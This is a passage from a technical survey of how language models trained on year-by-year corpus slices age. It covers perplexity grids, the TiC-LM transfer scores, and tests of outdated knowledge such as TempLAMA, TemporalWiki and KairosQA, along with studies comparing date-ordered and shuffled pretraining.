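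Their perplexity results matter more for a time-sliced corpus. They trained GPT-2 further on unlabelled text from each period and tested the resulting models on text from other periods. Perplexity rose with the time gap between training and test text in every domain, fastest on Twitter and slowest on restaurant reviews. The 10,000 most frequent words also changed least in the reviews. A yearly series of models tested on reviews might therefore show almost no ageing, while the same models tested on tweets would look outdated within a year or two.

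In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) rebuilt C4, a filtered Common Crawl collection from 2019, using crawls from other years, and trained models on each version. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same labelled examples for five of Luu and colleagues' tasks, so that only the pretraining year differed. Models did worse on test text from before or after their pretraining year, and fine-tuning did not close the gap. The effect was stronger for models with 1.5 billion parameters than for ones with 20 million. They warn that this can distort comparisons between old and new models, because the age of the test favours one of them.

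### One model for every year

Thomas and colleagues produced the fullest grids so far. They trained 35 models of 411 million parameters, each on a single year of FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024) or DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022). All the models had the same design, tokenizer, number of training tokens and random seed. The researchers tested each model on 67 million tokens from each year of its own corpus and calculated excess loss as defined above.

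In all three corpora, excess loss is lowest when the training and test years are close and grows smoothly as they move apart. It grows faster when the test year is later than the training year. Within a given pair of years, excess loss is also usually higher when the model is trained on the earlier year and tested on the later one than the reverse. Since the three corpora went through different filters, a single filter is unlikely to have produced the pattern.

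Thomas and colleagues consider the asymmetry natural because time runs in one direction. A 2014 model's training data cannot include a name that nobody had heard of until 2020, while a 2020 model's data often includes text about 2014. Sorting pages by crawl date adds to the asymmetry because a 2020 slice includes many older pages. The grid would therefore be asymmetric even if the language changed equally in both directions.

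There is a less interesting possible cause, which a grid cannot rule out on its own. Suppose that the loss is a sum of the difficulty of the test year $h_t$, the general weakness of the model $q_s$, and a cost of distance $c$ that is the same in both directions:

$$L(s,t) = h_t + q_s + c(|t-s|), \qquad c(0)=0$$

The difficulty $h_t$ cancels in the excess loss, which becomes $q_s - q_t + c(|t-s|)$. For an earlier year $a$ and a later year $b$, the difference between going forward and going back is then

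$$\Delta L(a,b)-\Delta L(b,a) = 2\,(q_a-q_b)$$

If later models are slightly better on everything, perhaps because later web pages make better training material, the forward penalty will look larger than the backward one even if distance in time hurts equally in both directions. A small difference between models is enough to produce the pattern in the invented grid, where the forward penalty is 0.08 over four years and 0.18 over eight, and the backward penalty is 0.05 and 0.12. These figures would all follow if each model were 0.015 better on text from any year than the model before it. The true penalty for distance would then be 0.065 over four years and 0.15 over eight, in either direction.

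Training every model on the same number of tokens does not exclude this, since the quality of the tokens may differ. FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM-Baseline's quality scores hardly changed over the years, which is reassuring, but the DatedGPT models' scores on HellaSwag rose almost every year despite equal training. Part of the asymmetry is very likely real, given the new names and Luu and colleagues' results on documents dated by when people wrote them, but how much is an open question. A builder could estimate $q_s$ by testing all the models on text about subjects that change slowly, and then subtract it.

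### The summary scores of TiC-LM

Li and colleagues reduce each grid to three numbers. They write $E_{i,j}$ for the loss of the model trained up to month $i$ on held-out text from month $j$, and subtract the loss $E^*_j$ of a single reference model, the last one in the series retrained about every two years:

$$R_{i,j} = E_{i,j} - E^*_j$$

With $T$ months, the three scores are

$$\text{same month} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} R_{i,i}$$

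$$\text{earlier months} = \frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{j<i} R_{i,j}, \qquad \text{later months} = \frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{j>i} R_{i,j}$$

They call these in-distribution performance, backward transfer and forward transfer, the three columns in the earlier table of continued runs. Forward transfer, the score for later months, measures ageing. It was 0.145 for the run that trained only on new text. Since $e^{0.145}\approx 1.156$, the models' perplexity on text from after their cutoff was about 16% higher than the reference model's. To save compute, Li and colleagues tested only twelve checkpoints, about one a year, so the later months were on average roughly four years past the model's cutoff.

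On the Wikipedia pages in the test text, the same run scored 0.059, which means a perplexity about 6% higher. On pages from a list of news sites it scored 0.099, or about 10%. The gap is smaller for news than for the web as a whole, even though news sites report new events. If new facts caused most of the gap, news would have the largest one. The web as a whole also changes in which sites it includes and how their pages look, and using a fixed list of sites removes much of that change.

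Li and colleagues chose a single reference model because subtracting the loss of each month's own model can make a bad series look good, as it does in their results. The excess loss of a series on later months is roughly its score for later months minus its score for the same month, because the reference model cancels. This gives 0.145 + 0.011 = 0.156 for the run trained only on new text and 0.163 − 0.037 = 0.126 for the series retrained about every two years. The retrained series therefore seems to age less, although its actual loss on later months is higher. It often relied on an out-of-date model, so it did badly on the current month, which made its results on later months look better by comparison.

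A common reference also has drawbacks. The reference model's training data included text from the test months, so it is hard to match. But it had only half as many tokens as the longer continued runs, which is why some scores are below zero. A researcher with separately trained yearly models can report both measures without extra training. If the measures disagree, one of the models on the diagonal is probably weak.

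These scores and Longpre and colleagues' result make it unlikely that bigger models age more slowly. In the retrained series, the score for later months was 0.154 with 1 billion parameters and 0.163 with 3 billion, each compared with a reference of the same size. The larger models also had the larger gap on Wikipedia and news pages, by less than 0.01 each time. A larger model probably learns more about its own period, so a larger reference gains more from training on the later months.

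Test pages can leak unnoticed into the training text of a grid. Li and colleagues took their test pages from a separate part of the corpus but did not remove duplicates between the parts or between months, so a page that stayed online could be in the test set for one month and the training set for another. They made a second version of the tests without pages that matched the training text, and losses relative to the reference were strongly correlated between the two versions. Yearly slices need the same check, because shared pages make neighbouring years look more alike than they are.

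### What the grid cannot separate

Each cell of the grid is the average loss over millions of tokens. When the 2014 model does worse than the 2020 model on 2020 text, at least four causes may contribute, and the excess loss combines their effects.

The 2014 model may predict 2020 text poorly because it lacks later facts, such as who won an election, or words that came into use after 2014. It may also be unfamiliar with the form of newer pages. Cookie notices, for instance, became common on European sites in the late 2010s, and some remain in the extracted plain text. A model trained on thousands of them predicts the next one almost perfectly, unlike an older model. The crawler may also have visited different sites, so that the 2020 text contains kinds of writing that existed in 2014 but were rare in that year's slice.

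Li and colleagues suspect that formatting affected their results, and partly for this reason they built a Wikipedia test that scores only proper nouns. Scoring selected words, as Lazaridou and colleagues also did, is the most practical way to separate the causes of the total excess loss. A builder could calculate the excess loss once over all words and once without the words missing from the older slice. The difference is roughly the contribution of new words. The remainder still combines the effects of facts, form and coverage, since a new fact often consists of old words in a new combination.

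The shape of the grid gives some evidence about coverage. Common Crawl suddenly widened its range of sites in 2017. If that were the main cause of the excess loss, the grid would have low values within the years up to 2016 and within the years from 2017 on, and high values between the two periods. Thomas and colleagues report smooth growth instead, so this one change can't explain most of the effect. Gradual changes in coverage, however, would produce the same pattern as gradual changes in language.

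### What a fixed domain mix removes

Fixing the shares of news and Wikipedia, as in Time Machine GPT, removes the part of the coverage problem caused by one model training on more news than another. The test sets need fixed shares too. If the 2018 test text is 30% news and the 2016 test text is 60%, excess loss corrects for the difference in difficulty, but the two columns measure the ageing of different mixtures. Filling in separate grids for news and Wikipedia is simpler and also shows which source ages faster.

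The effects of changes within each source, such as a different list of newspapers or a new page layout, are still mixed with the effects of the new facts, words and styles that the builder wants to measure, although this is less of a problem for Wikipedia text.

A rolling window can also move the lowest loss off the grid's diagonal. Under Drinkall and colleagues' weighting, with equal amounts of news from every year, 52% of the 2019 model's news dates from 2018 or 2019. The 2020 model gets 71% of its news from 2018 to 2020, so it has more text from within a year of 2019 than the 2019 model does. It may well predict 2019 news better, which would make its excess loss negative without any error in training. Training each model on text from a single year, as Thomas and colleagues did, avoids this. With a window, it is safer to look for the lowest loss in each column than to assume it lies on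 the diagonal.

Most Wikipedia articles appear in every slice with few changes, so a test article from the 2015 snapshot is a near-copy of one that the 2014 model may have trained on. The builder therefore has to choose the test pages before making the first slice and keep them out of all twelve. The 10,000 core articles can't be used for testing, because every model trained on them. A 2015 news article held out for testing has to stay out of every slice from 2015 to 2019, since the five-year window would otherwise include it.

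## Measuring how knowledge goes out of date

A model can get a changing fact wrong for three reasons, and a study of outdated knowledge has to distinguish them. One such fact is who chairs the US Federal Reserve, a post that Jerome Powell took over from Janet Yellen in February 2018.

A *missing* fact is one that the training text never stated, or stated too rarely for the model to learn. If hardly any page in a 2018 slice mentions who chairs the Federal Reserve, the model trained on it cannot name the chair. An *expired* fact was correct at the cutoff but changed afterwards, so a model trained on a 2015 slice names Yellen when asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019. An *outvoted* fact is in the training text, but more pages state an older one. A 2018 slice may contain hundreds of articles about Powell but thousands about Yellen, so the model trained on it may still name Yellen.

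The 2015 and 2018 models give the same wrong answer here, and only their cutoffs show that the causes differ. A time-sliced corpus is built to produce expired facts in the model. Missing and outvoted facts depend on how the builder filled the slice.

### Why perplexity hides the difference

Suppose a 500-token article names the Federal Reserve chair once, and an outdated model's total loss on the name is 5 nats higher than a current model's. This raises the average loss by 0.01 nats per token and the perplexity by 1%. An advantage of 0.01 nats per token on ordinary words would cancel the difference. The effect is even smaller when a model has learned the new fact but still gives the old one a higher probability. A model that gives Yellen a probability of 80% and Powell 15% has a loss of 1.9 nats on Powell's name, compared with 0.2 for a model with the probabilities reversed. Over the whole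 article, that adds only 0.003 to the average loss.

Measuring perplexity only on names helps, but even then it can disagree with how often a model answers correctly. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) started with T5, a Google model that fills in hidden passages of text. They trained nine copies further, each on news from one year between 2010 and 2018, and a tenth on news from all nine years in shuffled order. These are temporally adapted models, because T5 had already trained on web text from April 2019. The researchers then had each yearly copy fill in hidden names and dates in unseen articles from its own year.

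The copies trained on a single year gave better answers than the copy trained on all the years. Their F1 score, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, was 33.4 against 30.6. But their perplexity on the same hidden names and dates was 17% worse (13.62 against 11.68). Dhingra and colleagues conclude that, for perplexity, training on more text matters more than training on text from the right year. Perplexity also heavily penalises a confident wrong guess, while F1 looks only at the answer the model gives.

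### TempLAMA's dated questions

TempLAMA is a set of fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers change over time. Dhingra and colleagues built it from the November 2020 snapshot of Wikidata, the database of structured facts that accompanies Wikipedia. They kept the 482,000 facts that had a start or end date after 2010 and linked two subjects with Wikipedia pages. They then looked for subjects with different answers at different times and chose the nine relations with the most subjects of this kind, including employer, sports team, political party and head of government.

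"Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases" uses one template sentence for each relation, such as "[subject] plays for ___", and fills in the 1,000 most frequent subjects to make questions like "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___". Each year in which an answer held is a separate question, so the correct answer for Ronaldo is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. If two answers held in the same year, either counts. The dataset has 50,310 questions covering 2010 to 2020.

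On the questions for 2010 to 2018, the copy of the model trained on all nine years shuffled together scored 28.1, and the copies trained on a single year each scored 28.5. The single-year copies did better on answers that stayed correct for less than five years but worse on longer-lasting ones. They scored lower on questions for other years, and their scores fell more steeply for later years than for earlier ones.

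The wrong answers show that the shuffled copy tends to give the answer that is more common in its training text, whatever the date in the question. It named Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, although Powell had taken over within its training period. It also named Theresa May as the British head of government in 2011, when David Cameron held the post, so the error can favor a newer name as well as an older one.

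Dhingra and colleagues reduced this problem by putting the year in front of every training text, as in "year: 2014". A single model trained this way on all nine years scored 29.6. On questions for 2019 and 2020 it scored 22.2, compared with 19.8 for the model trained without dates. Neither model could predict any answer that changed after 2018, and the dated model did better only because it retained more of the answers that stayed the same.

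TempLAMA suits a yearly series because each model's cutoff supplies the date. A point-in-time model from 2014 should complete the Ronaldo sentence with the 2014 answer, and a researcher can sort wrong completions by likely cause. An answer that was right in an earlier year suggests that older text outweighed newer text, provided that the slice contains the newer answer. If no past or present answer gets much probability, the fact is probably missing.

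Errors in Wikidata carry over into the questions. If a fact has no start date, Dhingra and colleagues assume it held from 2010. F1 is also lenient, giving half credit to a model that answers "Real Madrid" when the correct answer is its rival, "Atlético Madrid".

### TemporalWiki's changed and unchanged facts

To test whether an update taught a model new facts without damaging old ones, Jang and colleagues made two sets of test facts, or probes, from the Wikidata snapshots that matched their monthly Wikipedia training sets. Wikidata stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii. An algorithm looks up every fact from the newer snapshot in the older one. It labels a fact unchanged if the older snapshot contains an identical one, and changed if the subject is new, has gained that relation, or now has a different object for the same relation.

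Most Wikidata facts labelled as changed are useless for testing, because Wikidata and Wikipedia are edited separately. Jang and colleagues kept a changed fact only if the subject's article was in that month's training set and mentioned the object. They also dropped objects longer than five words and limited how often each subject, relation or object could appear. Of the 1.2 million facts labelled as changed between August and September 2021, 1,776 remained.

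TemporalWiki scores each fact by writing its subject, relation and object in a row and measuring the model's perplexity on that text. The table gives results for the first and last of the four monthly updates. "Replay" mixes text from the August 2021 Wikipedia snapshot into the training data.

| Model | Unchanged, Aug–Sept | Changed, Aug–Sept | Unchanged, Nov–Dec | Changed, Nov–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
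| Not updated since August | 386 | 365 | 357 | 452 |
| Updated on whole snapshots | 379 | 360 | 381 | 435 |
| Updated on the differences only | 409 | 284 | 392 | 365 |
| Updated on the differences, with replay | 338 | 275 | 314 | 323 |

The perplexities are high because a subject, a relation and an object in a row do not make a natural sentence. They can be compared only within a column, since each month has its own facts. In the first month, training on the differences lowered perplexity on changed facts by 22% compared with the model that was not updated, and raised it on unchanged facts by 6%. Training on the whole snapshot, which contained the same new sentences among billions of old tokens, had almost no effect on the changed facts, as expected if the old text outweighs the new.

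As with edits to Wikipedia articles, a "changed" label doesn't always mean that the world changed. If a volunteer adds the birthplace of a painter who died in 1850, the painter gains a relation and the algorithm counts this as a changed fact. A model that gets this fact wrong has a gap in its knowledge, but the gap isn't due to outdated knowledge. For a yearly series, it would be better to keep only the facts whose object was replaced and to check the start date Wikidata gives for the new object.

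### TiC-LM's test on proper nouns

Li and colleagues extended the same idea from four months to ten years. They collected old Wikipedia dumps from the Internet Archive, the earliest from November 2014, and compared each with the next, first by paragraph and then by sentence, ignoring differences in capitalization and punctuation. This gave 61 monthly tests up to 2024, each with 10,000 changed and 10,000 unchanged passages.

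A program that labels parts of speech then picks out the proper nouns, and only those count towards the score. If $N_d$ is the set of proper-noun tokens in passage $d$, and $c_{<n}$ is the text before token $n$, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{ppl}_{\text{noun}}=\exp\left(\frac{\sum_{d}\sum_{n\in N_d}-\log P(n\mid c_{<n})}{\sum_{d}|N_d|}\right)$$

The model still reads the whole passage, but its loss on ordinary words no longer counts toward the score. However, the test misses facts expressed as numbers, such as populations and dates. It also scores names that stayed the same in a changed passage. In a sentence that reports a new chair of the Federal Reserve, "Federal Reserve" counts as much as the chair's name.

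The results suggest that the test measures more than expired facts. The run trained only on new text had about 7.5% higher perplexity on names in later months than the reference model in changed passages, and about 5.8% higher in unchanged ones. If the unchanged passages contained only facts that predated the model's cutoff, the second figure should be much smaller than the first. But "unchanged" means only that the passage is the same as in the previous dump. A passage written in 2021 can count as unchanged in a 2023 test, although a model from 2016 could not have trained on it.

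Anyone who has reconstructed Wikipedia for every year can avoid this by directly comparing the slice for the model's cutoff with the slice for the test year. Passages that are the same in both test what the model has retained, and passages that differ test what has gone out of date.

Models often did best on a given month's Wikipedia test after training on crawls from years later, even without replay. One explanation is that later crawls repeat old facts. Another, suggested by Li and colleagues, is that Common Crawl may take a long time to pick up the current version of a Wikipedia article. Either way, a model's knowledge of a period can keep improving as it trains on data from well after that period, and a model with a 2016 cutoff may know 2013 better than 2016.

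### Date-ordered against shuffled training

Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this delay, *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. They trained two models of 6 billion parameters, each on 2.5 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. They trained one on the crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order and the other on the crawls from 2020 to 2024 in shuffled order, which is the usual practice.

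Most of their models had F1 scores between 1.5% and 10% on TAQA, an existing set of questions about changing facts, so they first built an easier set, KairosQA, again from Wikidata. They started with 17 million dated facts and kept those about subjects with known Wikipedia page views. From these they selected facts whose answer changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, then kept only the most-viewed fifth of the subjects. This left more than 7,000 questions, about 40% of them on which team an athlete played for and about 20% on who won an award.

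Each question names a year, and most of the wrong options are correct answers for other years. One question is which species was insect of the year in 2024, with the winners from 2022, 2023 and 2025 as the other options. To choose correctly, the model has to connect the right insect with the right year. The researchers first show the model five solved examples, then take the option it gives the highest likelihood as its answer. They also have the model write its own answer and score that by F1.

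The table gives the accuracy of the finished date-ordered model by the year in the question. Guessing would score about 25%. The last column is for a model that Pilchen and colleagues made by averaging the parameters of the eight yearly checkpoints, each weighted twice as heavily as the one before.

| Year in the question | Date-ordered, final | Average of yearly checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1 | 32.3 |
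| 2019 | 33.2 | 32.3 |
| 2020 | 32.4 | 31.7 |
| 2021 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| 2022 | 35.2 | 33.8 |
| 2023 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
| 2024 | 38.6 | 33.5 |
| 2025 | 38.3 | 29.6 |

The date-ordered model does best on 2024, and each of its earlier checkpoints also does best on the year before its cutoff. The shuffled model does best on 2015 and 2020, and its accuracy for 2024 falls almost to chance, although it trained on that year's crawl. The open models tested show a similar decline. Larger ones score higher in every year but still score lower for recent years. From 2023 on, the date-ordered model does better than much larger open models.

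The drawback is that the final model knows less about earlier years, scoring 13.6 points above guessing on 2024 but only 7.4 points above it on 2020. Each year has more than 6,000 questions, so chance accounts for little of that gap. The model does slightly better on 2018 than on 2020, so the loss doesn't simply increase with a fact's age. Facts from 2018 had two more years of crawls in which to be repeated, which may have offset some of the forgetting.

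Attempts to recover the old knowledge failed. The averaged model in the table is worse than the final model in every year. Replaying pages from the 2020 crawl as half of the training mix for the last 30,000 steps slightly improved multiple-choice accuracy on older facts but lowered it on facts from 2021 to 2025.

Training in date order did not harm general ability. According to *Helium 6B*, the release page from Kyutai, the French laboratory behind the study, both models average 77.0 across ten standard tests. The date-ordered model scores higher on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge (59.2 against 56.9), and lower on HellaSwag (78.9 against 81.2).

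Pilchen and colleagues attribute the shuffled model's delay to repetition, and an example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose each year's crawl mentions the holder of some post ten times, the post changes hands at the start of 2023, and half the mentions after that come from old pages still naming the previous holder. A slice of the 2024 crawl alone has five mentions of each person. A five-year window ending in 2024 has 40 mentions of the previous holder and 10 of the new one, and a cumulative slice starting in 2013 has 110 and 10. A model trained on the shuffled window or the cumulative slice is likely to name the previous holder, even though nothing in its slice is misdated.

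This matters for series like DatedGPT, which train each model separately on web text sorted by crawl date. Such a model may be free of leakage, yet its knowledge may be several years out of date at its cutoff. The effective-cutoff probe described earlier can also detect this gap. In a backtest, the gap makes the model a weaker forecaster than a well-informed person would have been at the time.

The comparison has one flaw, which is that only the date-ordered model trained on the 2025 crawl. Since the date-ordered checkpoints do best on the year before their cutoff, pages from 2025 probably helped that model answer questions about 2024. It would be fairer to compare the date-ordered checkpoint from 2024 with the shuffled model after the same number of tokens, 2.2 trillion, and Kyutai has released both. Pilchen and colleagues did compare models trained on equal numbers of tokens, and the shuffled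 ones showed nearly the same decline at every stage of training, so the extra year is unlikely to explain the whole result.

One of their side experiments bears on whether later web text is simply better training material. The researchers keep the learning rate constant through most of the run and lower it over a final 30,000 steps for each yearly checkpoint. When they used pages from 2024 instead of 2021 for the last steps of the 2021 model, its average on the standard tests rose from 71.7 to 73.2. Later pages might contain copies of the tests, but the result fits the steady rise in the DatedGPT models' HellaSwag scores.

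### How quickly a model learns the next change

If a builder trains each year's model starting from the previous year's, the order of the earlier text may also affect how easily the model learns new facts. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, tested this on invented biographies, where they controlled every fact. They used 25,000 people, more for the larger models, and wrote 1,000 short records about each, dated from 2000 to 2024. Birthdays stayed the same, fields of study changed a few times, and employers changed often. They trained models of 110 to 682 million parameters on the same records, either in date order or shuffled.

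They then taught each model one new fact at a time, such as a new employer, and counted the training steps until the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The date-ordered models needed 27% to 58% fewer steps than the comparison models, across model sizes and for records with and without dates. Among the largest models trained on undated records, the date-ordered models needed 49 steps and the comparison models needed 118.

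Zhao and Zhu estimate the number of steps as

$$\hat N=\frac{D_0}{\eta A\,\lVert g_0\rVert_1}$$

where $D_0$ is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ is a constant fitted once for all the models, and $\lVert g_0\rVert_1$ is the size of the first gradient, meaning how strongly the new fact initially pushes on the parameters. Predicted and observed steps had a correlation of 0.91. The initial gap was often about the same for both kinds of model, but the first gradient was 1.2 to 2.8 times larger in the date-ordered ones.

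These models forgot much more than Pilchen and colleagues' did. They answered well about the years they had just trained on and poorly about all others, even when the question stated the year. Zhao and Zhu explain that neighbouring records of a person nearly always agree, so a model that trains on them in order gains almost nothing from using the date. Shuffling puts records with different employers close together, so the model has to use the year to tell them apart. Unlike the invented records, real web crawls keep repeating old facts, which probably explains why the date-ordered model trained on Common Crawl still did better than guessing for every year.

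Zhao and Zhu got the best results by shuffling the records up to 2020 and putting those from 2021 to 2024 in date order. The model answered well about both periods and learned new facts in 16% to 44% fewer steps than one trained on the same records fully shuffled. A builder of a continued series could likewise shuffle the text up to the first cutoff and put later text in date order. Nobody has yet shown that the reduction in steps holds when a model trains on a whole new year of text rather than on single facts.

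### The temporal variability score

The score that Su and colleagues computed from the larger PIT models has a different purpose, to show which ordinary test questions depend on knowledge that is unevenly spread across years. If $L_y(i)$ is the average loss per token of the year-$y$ model on question $i$ together with its correct answer, the score described earlier is

$$\mathrm{TVS}(i)=\frac{\mathrm{std}_y\,L_y(i)}{\mathrm{mean}_y\,L_y(i)},\qquad y\in\{2017,\dots,2024\}$$

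Su and colleagues computed it for 16,239 questions from six standard tests of common sense, school science and academic knowledge. Shorter questions tend to have higher scores, so they sorted each test into ten groups by length and split each group into thirds by score. They then followed six other models through training.

Early in training, the models did about equally well on questions with low and high scores. By the end, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher on the high-scoring questions, averaged over 36 combinations of model and test, and it was higher in 34 of the 36. These points are on a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect result is 100, so on a four-option test the gap is about 5.5 percentage points of raw accuracy.

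Much of the advantage comes from difficulty, since questions with high scores also tend to have lower losses. Controlling for average loss halves the advantage. When Su and colleagues also controlled for how accurate the PIT models were and how clearly they preferred the correct answer to the best wrong one, the advantage fell to 1.4 points and was positive in only 22 of 36 combinations, which could easily happen by chance. With the control for average loss alone, the advantage is clearest on the science and academic tests, at 6.9 points.

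The score does not measure outdated knowledge. One high-scoring question asks how to tell when baked goods are done, and the answer (when they turn golden brown) was the same in 2017 and 2024. Su and colleagues also trained small models on invented text and found that the score rose when the evidence for an answer varied between periods, but not when every period contained the same even mixture of conflicting answers. The score can therefore help identify facts missing from some slices, but it can miss a fact that every slice contradicts more often than it supports. It also does not depend on the order of the years, so it can't be used to distinguish a fact that expired in 2020 from one that entered the slices that year.

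### Small models and missing facts

Small models answer few factual questions correctly, so most of these studies score likelihood instead. Li and colleagues also made a question-answering version of their Wikipedia test, but their models, with up to 3 billion parameters, scored too low to show any trends. Even the 6-billion-parameter model of Pilchen and colleagues writes poor answers about less famous people. For 2024, its F1 score is about 0.40 on the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 on the less popular half, even though every subject in the test is among the most viewed.

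For models the size of Time Machine GPT, a researcher can compare two likelihoods instead of asking for an answer. Let $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ be the earlier and later holders of a post, and $x$ a sentence that ends just before the name:

$$m_y = \log P_y(a_{\text{new}}\mid x)-\log P_y(a_{\text{old}}\mid x)$$

If $m_y$ is −3.0 for the 2017 model, −0.5 for 2018 and 1.2 for 2019, the new name overtakes the old one about a year after a change in early 2018. Some names are easier to predict than others, so the change in $m_y$ from year to year is more informative than its level. The test sentence has to mention the office. Drinkall and colleagues tested leaders' names without context, which shows when a model has learned a name but not when it has connected the name with the office. Powell joined the Federal Reserve's board in 2012, so a model could have learned his name from financial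 news years before he became chair.

The facts in a small training set also depend on chance, since each Time Machine GPT model trained on only a random sample of the ordinary Wikipedia articles. Before calling a fact outdated, the researcher should search the slice for passages that mention both the subject and the answer. If there are none, the fact is missing from the slice. Questions about the 10,000 core subjects largely avoid this problem.

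The choice of questions can also favour later models. Pilchen and colleagues selected subjects by Wikipedia page views, and TempLAMA starts from a 2020 snapshot. An athlete who became famous in 2021 may be a popular subject today, but few pages mentioned him in 2014, so the 2014 model scores lower than it would on questions about people who were famous that year. The test is fairer to early models if it includes only subjects that appear more than a fixed number of times in the earliest slice.
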